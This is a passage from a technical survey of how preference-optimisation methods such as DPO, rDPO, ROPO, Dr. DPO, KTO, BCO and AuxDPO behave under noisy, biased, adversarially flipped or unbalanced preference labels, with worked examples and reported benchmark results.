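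The same correction works when a separate reward model learns from the comparisons and PPO then trains the policy. On the flipped film-review labels, ordinary PPO scored 0.78, the smoothed version 0.87 and the corrected version 0.94. Smoothing therefore recovered almost half of the 0.21 that PPO lost to the flips, although Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that it fails here as it does for DPO.

The second task used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with no added flips and an unknown error rate. The researchers tried assumed error rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. rDPO ranked test pairs best at 0.1, so they used that rate for both rDPO and cDPO. Another language model then compared each policy's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table gives the percentage improvement in win rate over the model before preference learning.

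| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.20 | 45.78 |
| cDPO | 18.34 | 39.16 |
| rDPO | 24.32 | 51.20 |

rDPO came first with both models, by about 2 points and 5 points over DPO, but the paper gives no error bars for these figures. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to cDPO, which had to use the rate that worked best for rDPO. Nor does that rate show that 10% of the dataset's labels are wrong, because the researchers chose it by accuracy on test labels that may contain errors of their own.

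## What if the noise rate is unknown, uneven or chosen by an adversary?

rDPO, the loss that cancels random flips on average, needs the flip rate as an input, and nobody knows that rate for a real preference dataset. It also assumes that every label is equally likely to flip.

### A wrong guess at the flip rate

Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B and 20% of labels flip, so 74% of the recorded labels favour A. If the developer assumes a flip rate of $\hat\varepsilon$, rDPO fits a preference of

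$$\frac{0.74-\hat\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}.$$

The table shows the result for several guesses, and for a second pair on which only 60% of people prefer A.

| Assumed flip rate (true rate 20%) | True preference 0.60 | True preference 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 0.560 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.575 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.600 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.650 | 1.10 |

The last figure is impossible for a probability. With a guess of 30%, the average rDPO loss on the pair with a true preference of 0.90 is $1.1\,\ell(m) - 0.1\,\ell(-m)$, where $\ell$ is the DPO loss and $m$ is the scaled gap in favour of A. As $m$ grows, $\ell(m)$ vanishes and $\ell(-m)$ approaches $m$, so the loss falls without limit, by about 0.1 per unit of $m$. Training therefore keeps pushing B's probability towards zero until the developer stops it. With these two rates, this happens on every pair where more than 83% of people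 agree.

Underestimating the noise rate does less harm than overestimating it. With plenty of data, any assumed rate between zero and the true one brings the fitted preference closer to the truth than plain DPO does. Liang and colleagues point out that rDPO is fully noise-tolerant only when the assumed rate is exact.

The noise rate can't be estimated from the labels on a single pair, since a split of 74 to 26 could also come from a true preference of 0.74 with no flips. Comparisons among three responses can help, because flips stop the Bradley–Terry gaps from adding up. But the gaps also fail to add up when people's real preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry, so anyone using this method could mistake those preferences for errors.

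### Flips that depend on the pair

Flipping labels at a uniform rate below one half shrinks every preference towards an even split by the same factor, so it never reverses an order, but uneven flips can. Suppose 100 people compare a short answer, A, with a padded one, B. Sixty prefer A, but fifteen of them choose B because they mistake length for effort, while everyone who prefers B chooses it. Only 15% of the labels are wrong, yet B leads by 55 to 45. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO trained on these labels divides the reference odds of A over B by about 7, whereas the true preferences would have led it to multiply them by about 58.

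Correcting for random flips makes this worse. With the correct overall flip rate of 15%, rDPO moves the recorded 0.45 further from one half, to 0.43, and divides the odds by 18.

Close calls are more subtle. Annotators probably make more mistakes when two responses are nearly equal, and as long as the flip rate on a pair is below one half and equal in both directions, the majority on that pair survives. The overall ranking may not. Take three responses with these preferences:

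| Pair | True preference | Flip rate | Recorded preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 40% | 0.520 |
| A over C | 0.80 | 5% | 0.770 |
| B over C | 0.88 | 5% | 0.842 |

If the data contain each pair equally often, DPO's implied rewards rank the responses by Borda score, which here is the sum of a response's preference rates against the other two. Before the flips, A scores 1.40 and B scores 1.28. After them, A scores 1.29 and B scores 1.32, so DPO ranks B above A even though most of the recorded labels still favour A over B. This reversal requires true preferences that don't fit Bradley–Terry. If they did fit, and mistakes became rarer as the gap between two responses grew, the flips would not change the ranking.

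Liang and colleagues argue that uneven noise reduces to uniform noise, because swapping the two responses in a pair reverses the label. This argument works for a bias towards whichever response comes first on the screen, but not for a bias towards length, since a long response is still long after the swap.

### ROPO: a bounded term and a filter

Liang and colleagues designed ROPO to work without an estimate of the flip rate. Its loss adds a second term to DPO's:

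$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ROPO}} = \frac{4a}{(1+a)^2}\,\Big[-\log\sigma(m) + a\,\sigma(-m)\Big],$$

where $m$ is the scaled gap in favour of the recorded winner and $a$, which is 14 in the main experiments, sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is the sigmoid loss, which lies between 0 and 1. Like other symmetric losses, it keeps its minimiser when labels flip at random at a rate below one half, as Theorem 3.4 in the paper proves. That minimiser ranks the majority's response first with certainty.

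The theorem covers only the second term, and ROPO's full loss is not noise-tolerant. Setting the full loss's derivative to zero for a true preference of 0.9 gives a learned preference of 0.992 on clean labels and 0.965 when 20% of labels flip. With DPO, the learned preference falls from 0.90 to 0.74 under the same flips. ROPO is therefore less sensitive to flips, but it also turns a preference of 0.9 into near certainty. Liang and colleagues kept the DPO term partly to soften the learned preference, which might avoid discrimination against minorities.

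ROPO also periodically filters out the pairs with the highest loss, by default 20% of the data, and trains on the rest. Liang and colleagues prove that the best weights are all 0 or 1 when the number of retained pairs is fixed. They also prove that alternating between training and filtering never raises the total loss, but neither result shows that the dropped labels are wrong.

Whether a high loss indicates a flipped label depends partly on the shape of the loss function. Suppose 30% of labels flip and true preferences are split 60 to 40. A flipped label is guaranteed to have a higher DPO loss than a correct one only if the model's predicted preferences are within 4 percentage points of their final values, which is unlikely midway through training. With ROPO's bounded term, the same guarantee holds within 50 points. When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B to summarise Reddit posts,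 flipped labels made up 60% of the fifth of the data with the highest ROPO loss, and 34% of the fifth with the highest DPO loss. If 20% of all labels had flipped, removing the fifth with the highest ROPO loss would halve the flip rate to 10%, but it would also discard correct labels amounting to 8% of the dataset. The filter also drops sincere minority labels, because they have a high loss too.

To replace the dropped pairs, ROPO samples new responses to the same prompts, treats each as worse than the original responses, and adds the new pair with the lowest loss. An ablation on Mistral 7B and the UltraFeedback data measures how much each part contributes, using win rates against an older OpenAI model with GPT-4 as the judge.

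| Method | No added flips (%) | 20% flips (%) | 40% flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60 | 86.21 | 82.67 |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.19 | 87.58 | 86.34 |
| With filtering | 89.44 | 88.20 | 88.07 |
| With filtering and new pairs | 91.06 | 88.63 | 87.70 |

In this table, the loss adds 3.7 points at 40% flips and filtering adds 1.7, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part.

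### Dr. DPO: trust the labels that fit

Distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO), which Wu, Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the average of the DPO losses with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr}} = -\nu\,\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\nu}\big],$$

where the constant $\nu$ controls how strongly the method discounts labels that the policy finds unlikely. The formula has an exact interpretation. Imagine reweighting the dataset in the way that most reduces the average DPO loss, while paying a penalty of $\nu$ times the KL divergence from the original weights. The lowest achievable total is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr}}$. Most distributionally robust methods prepare for the least favourable reweighting, whereas this one takes the most favourable, which makes sense if the labels that fit worst are likely to be wrong.

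At $\nu = 1$ the method's loss is the negative logarithm of the average $\sigma(m)$, so minimising it is the same as minimising the average sigmoid loss, and uniform flips at a rate below one half don't change the minimiser. For $\nu$ above 1, the minimiser on a single pair turns odds of $o$ into $o^{\nu/(\nu-1)}$. At $\nu = 2$ the odds are squared, so a true preference probability of 0.9 becomes 0.988 on clean labels and 0.89 with 20% flips. As $\nu$ grows, the method approaches plain DPO. These results assume an average over the whole dataset, but in practice developers compute the average within each small batch.

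Dr. DPO does not require the flip rate as an input, but the developer still has to choose $\nu$ without knowing that rate. The method also weights each label by how well it matches the policy's current ranking of the responses, so biased flips that follow a learnable pattern can gain weight as the policy learns the pattern.

### Noise after a limited number of steps

Developers usually stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses this early phase for DPO, IPO and other pairwise losses. It measures how often the model's ranking of unseen pairs disagrees with clean labels.

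Early in training, every implicit reward gap is close to zero, so each label contributes a gradient of nearly the same size. If most labels are correct, their combined effect can outweigh that of the wrong ones, much as in KTO. Plain DPO may rank responses correctly on noisy data if training stops early enough, even though minimising its loss fully would give the wrong preference strengths.

The theorem concerns prompts in two clusters, where the right response is one token for the first cluster and a different token for the second. Each cluster spreads around a central direction in the model's $d$-dimensional representation, and $\gamma$ measures how tightly. With $N$ training pairs, a large enough angle between the clusters and a short enough training time, the guarantee applies with high probability whenever

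$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

and the share of wrong rankings is then at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. The flip rate doesn't appear in the second formula, so below the threshold more noise does not weaken the guarantee. The threshold itself approaches one half as the dataset grows. The number of pairs needed rises at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the same dependence on the flip rate as in the bound for rDPO.

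The bound is very sensitive to $\gamma$. With $d = 4{,}096$, the size of Llama's representation, the exponential factor is about $10^{-10}$ at $\gamma = 0.25$ and 0.37 at $\gamma = 0.05$.

Im and Li drop the assumption that training converges and need no noise-aware loss, but they assume a particular geometry and one-token responses. They also prove a version of their theorem for close calls, where annotators choose at random with odds that depend on the reward gap. They remark that the theorem should hold with the average flip rate when labels have different flip probabilities, because the proof controls the number of flipped labels. This can fail if the flips depend on content. Suppose the data form two equal-sized clusters and 30% of all labels flip, all in the first cluster, so 60% of that cluster's labels are wrong. If the two clusters lie at right angles, the first update teaches the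 model the wrong response for the whole first cluster.

Im and Li tested Llama-3.1 8B on Anthropic's collection of statements that do or don't express a given behaviour, using flip rates from 0 to 50% and ten runs at each. The distance between the average representations of the two kinds of statement was 18.3 for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions". With DPO, IPO and SLiC, accuracy stayed high up to a higher flip rate on the first behaviour. The instruction-tuned version of the model separated both behaviours better and tolerated more noise, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less well and tolerated less. So a flip rate that is harmless for one model can damage another. Im and Li suggest that developers measure this separation before training and choose a noise-aware method if it is small.

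### A limited budget of hostile flips

An adversary who can change labels will pick the ones that do the most damage, so we can't average over random flips. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) assumes only that the adversary flips at most $K$ of the $N$ labels. Its guarantees, like the bound for rDPO, cover log-linear policies, whose features stay fixed during training.

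For such a policy, let $v$ be the difference between the features of the recorded winner and loser. The DPO gradient on the pair is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,v$. Flipping the label reverses the signs of both $m$ and $v$, so the gradient becomes $\beta\,\sigma(m)\,v$. Since $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$, the change is $\beta v$, whatever the parameters are. A developer can therefore calculate how much each flip would change the gradient, $s = \beta\lVert v\rVert$, before training and without knowing which labels are false.

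Trim-K DPO removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. Let $s_{(j)}$ be the $j$-th highest score. For any choice of at most $K$ flips, the gradient differs from that of DPO on the full clean dataset by at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{K s_{(K+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{from removing pairs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}}_{\text{from surviving flips}}.$$

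If the parameters stay within a bounded region and the remaining pairs vary in every direction the parameters can move, they can stray at any step by at most this bound divided by the curvature of the loss. A softer version gives the high-scoring pairs less weight instead of removing them. Both versions can add a penalty on distance from the reference parameters, which increases the curvature but biases the result.

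The formula doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Under plain DPO, $K$ flips can change the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}/N$, which is already one of the terms above, so the bound for trimming is never smaller. Suppose 10 of 100 pairs score 1.5, the rest score 0.5, and the adversary has ten flips. The bound is 0.15 for plain DPO and 0.26 for Trim-K. Surviving flips account for only 0.06 of the 0.26, and the rest is an upper limit on the effect of removing pairs. Trimming has the better guarantee only when the actual effect is well below that limit. Yang and colleagues note that their stability theorem does not rank methods.

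The guarantee also fails if the developer sets $K$ below the true number of flips, and setting it too high throws away more correct labels. Trim-K removes the pairs whose responses differ most, which may be the most informative.

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They trained a log-linear model on sentence embeddings, not a language model, and measured its KL divergence from a policy trained on clean labels. When the flipped labels were on the highest-scoring pairs, which are the ones Trim-K removes, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018 and soft trimming reduced it to 0.064. The gain was much smaller when an adversary tried to steer training towards a chosen policy. With the same distance penalty for all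 three methods, the divergence was 0.130 for DPO, 0.123 for soft trimming and 0.118 for Trim-K. In smaller attacks, the bias from trimming and the penalty sometimes did more harm than the flipped labels.

### Comparisons at known flip rates

Three papers from 2026 flip a fixed share of the training labels and compare several objectives on the same data. Each paper's own method came first in its comparison. The papers support their robustness claims with experiments, not proofs.

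*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes DPO in two ways. Throughout training, it partly caps the highest losses in each batch. After 30% of the training steps, it also mixes the reversed label into the loss for the few pairs in each batch whose labels disagree most with the policy. The test used Pythia 2.8B and about 27,000 safety comparisons. Win rates came from GPT-4.1 mini's judgments, and a safety classifier counted unsafe responses.

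| Method | Win rate, no flips (%) | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | Unsafe, no flips (%) | Unsafe, 30% flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 69.1 |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| cDPO | 45.3 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 42.7 | 60.3 | 71.3 |
| IPO | 45.3 | 43.6 | 43.4 | 42.2 | 61.7 | 68.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 17.0 | 32.0 |
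| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 13.0 | 22.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that CompassDPO degrades more gracefully than the others. Its win rate falls the most, by 4.8 points compared with 2.4 for DPO, but DPO had improved little on the untrained model's score of 40.2. As a share of the improvement over that model, CompassDPO keeps 76% at 30% flips, Dr. DPO 74% and DPO 40%. Most of CompassDPO's lead over DPO exists before any labels are flipped, so that part can't come from resistance to the added noise. DPO's weak score on unflipped labels may also mean that its settings were poor for this model.

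Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, test whether each pair's ranking is fragile. Their method, GAPO, nudges the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the average gap between winners and losers in a batch, then gives less weight to the pairs whose own gap shrinks most. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs had 30.1% flipped labels at the end of training, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth, so GAPO picks out wrong labels only slightly better than chance. It also roughly doubles the time per training step.

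Their most useful test flips labels according to response length, creating a bias towards shorter responses. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and measured how often it ranked test pairs correctly. Once these flips reached 20%, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO, while GAPO still outperformed both. We would expect this if Dr. DPO learns the length pattern and then gives more weight to the labels that fit it.

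GAPO's advantage is less clear on Mistral 7B with 20% of labels flipped at random. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, was 27.8%, compared with 27.4% for Dr. DPO and 25.1% for SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy. The lead over Dr. DPO could be chance, because GAPO's score had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across three runs on unflipped labels. Without added flips, GAPO scored 35.7% and SimPO 32.1%, so the flips lowered GAPO's score slightly more (by 7.9 points, compared with 7.0).

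*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) corrects suspicious labels during training. It compares each pair's scaled gap with a running average, then splits the pair's weight between reinforcing the label, reversing it and treating the pair as a tie. Because the comparison is relative, a label that the policy mildly agrees with can still count as suspicious once most gaps are large. In a test with 5% injected flips, the method put 26.5% of the weight on reversal. Cho, Ahn and Yun warn that these weights are not calibrated probabilities.

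They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on labels with four flip rates and compared its responses with those of DPO trained on unflipped labels.

| Method | 5% flips (%) | 10% flips (%) | 20% flips (%) | 30% flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| ROPO | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

PLC-DPO and ROPO both score higher at 20% flips than at 5%, a sign that the figures are imprecise. They come from a single run on Vicuna, a set of 80 prompts, with a reward model as the judge. The standard error from the prompts alone is about 5 points, as large as PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO at 30% flips. Without added flips, PLC-DPO also had its largest advantage over DPO on Vicuna, where it scored 66.9%. It lost to DPO on two of the other six sets, scoring 42.5% and 45.8%.

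The ranking of the older methods changes between papers. Dr. DPO beats rDPO by about 10 points at every flip rate in the CompassDPO tests. But when Cho, Ahn and Yun averaged results over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, rDPO won 55.5% of its comparisons with DPO and Dr. DPO won 50.3%. ROPO, which came closest to PLC-DPO in the table above, had the lowest average of the six methods, 46.7%, and won 12.7% in its worst case.

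## What does unbalanced data do to these objectives?

Feedback data can contain too much of one label, as when a chatbot's annoyed users rate more often than its contented ones. This is mainly a problem for KTO. Annotators may also compare one pair of responses fifty times and another five times, or never compare some responses at all. These uneven or missing comparisons mainly affect DPO and IPO.

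### The approval rate at which KTO changes direction

Suppose many people label the same response, and a share $q$ of them call it desirable. Let $s$ be its scaled reward, measured from KTO's reference point. The average KTO loss on the response is

$$q\,\lambda_D\,(1-\sigma(s)) + (1-q)\,\lambda_U\,\sigma(s) = q\,\lambda_D - \big[q\,\lambda_D - (1-q)\,\lambda_U\big]\,\sigma(s).$$

If the bracket is positive, raising the response's reward lowers the loss. So KTO makes the response more likely when

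$$q > \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D+\lambda_U}.$$

With equal weights, KTO makes a response more likely only if more than half of its ratings are thumbs-up. This threshold can be badly wrong for unbalanced data. Suppose annoyed users are ten times as likely as contented ones to leave a rating. A response that 80% of users like then gets only 29% thumbs-up, so KTO makes it less likely. Setting $\lambda_D = 10$ and $\lambda_U = 1$ lowers the threshold to 9.1%, the share of thumbs-up a response gets when exactly half of users like it.

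Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded 90% of the desirable examples and set $\lambda_D = 13.33$ and $\lambda_U = 1$ to compensate. With these weights, the threshold is 7.0% of the remaining labels. In terms of a response's original share of desirable labels, $q_0$, the condition is $0.1 \times 13.33\,q_0 > 1-q_0$, or $q_0 > 0.43$. With both weights at 1, a response would have needed an original share above 91%.

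The right weights depend on why the data are unbalanced, which we can't tell from the counts. If satisfied and annoyed users are equally likely to leave ratings, ten times as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up accurately reflects how often users dislike the model's responses. Setting $\lambda_D = 10$ would then make a response more likely even if only 10% of the users who saw it liked it.

Large weights also magnify mistakes. Suppose 100 people rate a response that all of them dislike, and eight press thumbs-up by accident. With $\lambda_D = 13.33$, the eight mistakes have a combined weight of 107 against 92 for the correct labels, so KTO makes the response more likely. With equal weights, it would take more than 50 mistakes to do this. The discard experiment avoids this problem because discarding thumbs-up from the existing dataset also removed about 90% of any mistaken ones.

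### A weighting rule found by experiment

If $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}.$$

They found this range by trying different weights, and no theorem supports it. In tests on unbalanced samples from three datasets of human feedback, a ratio of 4:3 worked best, whichever label was less common. On UltraFeedback, the best ratio was 1:1. They suggest that ratios above 1 help because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. They also suggest that a ratio below 1 may suit tasks such as preventing toxic responses.

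Performance can change sharply within the recommended range. The table shows results for Zephyr-β-SFT on UltraFeedback, with equal numbers of the two kinds of example and $\lambda_U = 1$.

| $\lambda_D$ | Approval threshold (%) | GSM8K (%) | BBH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 67 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 57 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 50 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 43 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 33 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

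A weight of 1.33 is within the range, yet it scored 7.2 points lower on BBH than equal weights.

In the 2024 discard experiment with Llama-7B, KTO trained on as few as 10% of its desirable examples still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs. This is good evidence that KTO can learn from few desirable examples if they are representative. It is weaker evidence about real user ratings, because people don't decide at random whether to rate a response.

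Ethayarajh and colleagues also ran their one-response-per-prompt test with Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations. Keeping one response per prompt cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's responses to the supervised fine-tuning targets 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The 90% confidence intervals extend almost 4 points either way, so the one-response model's lead over DPO could be due to chance.

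### Binary Classifier Optimization

There is more theory for a close relative of KTO. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, train the policy as a classifier that predicts thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a response's scaled implied reward. Their main theorem links this to DPO. Let $a$ and $b$ be $\beta$ times the implied rewards of the winner and loser in a pair. Then

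$$-\log\sigma(a-b) \;<\; -\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(-b).$$

The left side is the DPO loss, and the right side is the classifier's loss on the same two responses. The right side equals $\log\big[(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b})\big]$. The product inside the log expands to $1+e^{-(a-b)}$, whose log is the DPO loss, plus the positive terms $e^{-a}$ and $e^{b}$, so the right side is larger. Because the right side has a separate term for each response, developers can compute it without paired responses.

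The bound is loose when both rewards fall together, as they often do in training. If $a=-2$ and $b=-4$, the DPO loss is 0.13 but the classifier's loss is 2.15. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) therefore subtracts a shift $\delta$ from both rewards, which leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The best shift for a single pair is the midpoint of its two rewards. Here that is −3, which lowers the classifier's loss to 0.63. When the data has no pairs, BCO uses the midpoint between the average rewards of thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses.

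Minimising BCO's upper bound on the DPO loss does not necessarily minimise the DPO loss itself. If 60% of people prefer A to B and developers split each comparison into two labels, the scaled gap that minimises BCO's loss is $2\log(0.6/0.4)$, twice DPO's. With $\beta = 0.1$, BCO would multiply the reference odds of A over B by about 3,300, while DPO would multiply them by about 58.

BCO averages its loss separately over thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples, so the number of each has no systematic effect. This is equivalent to setting the ratio in KTO's weighting rule to 1. The theorem supports this equal weighting because every pair contributes one winner and one loser to the bound, but it applies to BCO's logarithmic loss, not KTO's loss.

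The two labels may also come from different prompts. Suppose a model writes well but codes badly, so 80% of its thumbs-up are for writing and 80% of its thumbs-down are for coding. The bound holds only if both averages cover the same mix of prompts. BCO therefore weights each thumbs-down by how common its prompt is among thumbs-up relative to thumbs-down, which gives a thumbs-down for writing a weight of 4 and a thumbs-down for coding a weight of 0.25. This restores the bound but gives less weight to feedback about the model's main weakness.

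Jung and colleagues estimate these weights by training a small classifier to predict the label from the prompt, then using its predicted odds of a thumbs-up as the weights. Those odds also depend on the overall ratio of labels. If thumbs-down are ten times as common as thumbs-up, every weight is ten times too small unless developers correct for the ratio or train the classifier on equal numbers of each label.

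On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, KTO improved win rate only about half as much as DPO did. The classifier also did worse than DPO without the shift, but about as well overall with it. Jung and colleagues also report that the full method did best on three datasets where thumbs-up and thumbs-down came from different distributions. They built these datasets from UltraFeedback by counting a helpfulness score of 5 as thumbs-up and anything lower as thumbs-down, so these tests also did not include real users' decisions about whether to rate a response.

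Unbalanced data can also distort a reference point estimated from a batch. KTO estimates its reference point from mismatched prompts and responses. If most of those responses are undesirable, training may lower their probability after any prompt and make the estimate too low. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) modifies the BCO objective to reduce the bias from batch-based reference points.

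### When a few pairs get most of the comparisons

With paired data, an imbalance in the number of comparisons does no harm if the policy can represent the true rewards exactly. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what happens when it can't. They assume unlimited correct data that follow Bradley–Terry. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, $p_{ij}$ the true preference and $q_{ij}$ the preference that the policy's implied rewards predict. DPO then finds the policy that minimises

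$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,q_{ij}\big),$$

because the DPO loss on each pair equals this divergence plus a constant. If some policy fits every preference, the sum is zero there whatever the counts are. Otherwise DPO has to compromise, and it fits the pairs with the most comparisons best. Statisticians call such an estimator *misspecified*, because no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so it can't represent every reward function.

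The example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At the reference policy, $\theta$ is 0 and all three are equally likely. Any change that makes A more likely relative to C therefore makes B less likely relative to C.

Annotators compare A with B five times, B with C five times and A with C fifty times. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer A to C 73% of the time. Most of the comparisons are between A and C, so DPO increases $\theta$ to fit that pair, which lowers the probability of B, the best response.

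| Comparisons (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Method | $\theta$ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reference policy | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 5, 5, 50 | IPO | 0.10 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 0.97 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 10, 10, 10 | IPO | −0.10 | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 | 1.03 |

With the uneven counts, DPO ranks A above B even though people prefer B to A 73% of the time, and the trained policy is worse than the reference policy. More data in the same proportions would not help. If the other two counts stay at five, the ranking reverses once there are 19 comparisons of A with C.

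A separate reward model could learn all three rewards from the same data, and the policy would then move towards B. This requires the reward model to be flexible enough, and reward models are neural networks with limits too. The example is also extreme, because it uses one parameter and a language model has billions. It proves that reversals can happen under DPO even with clean, plentiful data, but not that they are common.

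### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the dataset an adjustable offset $\eta$, which it adds to the policy's scaled implied reward:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)] + \eta(x,y_w) - \eta(x,y_l)\Big).$$

The offsets account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. Without a constraint, they could explain every label and leave the policy with nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore requires that

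$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\eta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] = 0.$$

When $\beta$ is large and the policy stays near the reference policy, adding such an offset to the reward doesn't change which policy is best.

In the three-response example, the gradients at the reference policy are 1, −1 and 0, so the constraint forces A and B to have the same offset. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) split into an implied reward of (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and an offset of (1.5, 1.5, 0). This fits all three preferences exactly, so the counts no longer affect the result. AuxDPO reaches $\theta = -0.5$ with both sets of counts, for an average reward of 1.20. But the theory guarantees the best policy only for large $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the value that reproduces the DPO results in the table, the reward objective is highest near $\theta = -1$, where the average reward is 1.42.

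The exact constraint is hard to use in a large model because it has one equation per trainable parameter. With 8 billion parameters and 340,000 training pairs, there are far more equations than offsets, so in general only offsets of zero satisfy them all. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty computed on each batch and add a small term that keeps the offsets away from zero, but the proof does not cover this version.

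They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before preference learning, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. In further tests, AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO when only the last layer or a small set of added parameters could change, as we'd expect if the problem is that the policy can't represent the rewards. But none of the language-model experiments varied the number of comparisons per pair, so they don't show that AuxDPO corrects this kind of imbalance in practice.

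### Responses that nobody compares

The most extreme imbalance is a pair with no comparisons at all. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, ask how much of the response space the data must cover for DPO to work. They assume that the compared responses come from the reference policy. Their *global coverage* condition requires a constant $C$ such that, for every policy that training could return and every response,

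$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C.$$

Suppose this condition holds, and let $\epsilon$ be the mean squared error of DPO's scaled implied rewards on responses from the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that DPO then falls short of the best value of the reward objective by at most a multiple of $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$. DPO fails in the three-response example above even though the example satisfies the condition with $C=3$. This is consistent with the bound because a policy that can't represent the true rewards can't make $\epsilon$ small.

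When coverage fails, even tiny errors in a policy's scaled rewards can make the reward objective minus infinity. Suppose the reference policy produces only A and B, and never a third response, C. Consider a policy whose scaled rewards for A and B are both 0.01 too low. The gap between them is correct, but with $\beta = 0.1$ their probabilities add up to only $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$, so C gets the other 9.5%. If the rewards are 0.1 too low, C gets 63%. In either case the KL divergence from the reference policy, which the objective penalizes, is infinite.

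A policy can fit the comparisons perfectly and still give most of its probability to responses outside the data. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a DPO minimiser can shift any amount of probability to such responses and still minimise the loss, as long as the probability ratios between responses in the data stay the same. For example, a policy that gives C 99% of the time can fit the comparisons of A and B perfectly. The IPO loss also depends only on gaps between implied rewards, and Song and colleagues prove that a minimiser of this loss can fail in the same way.

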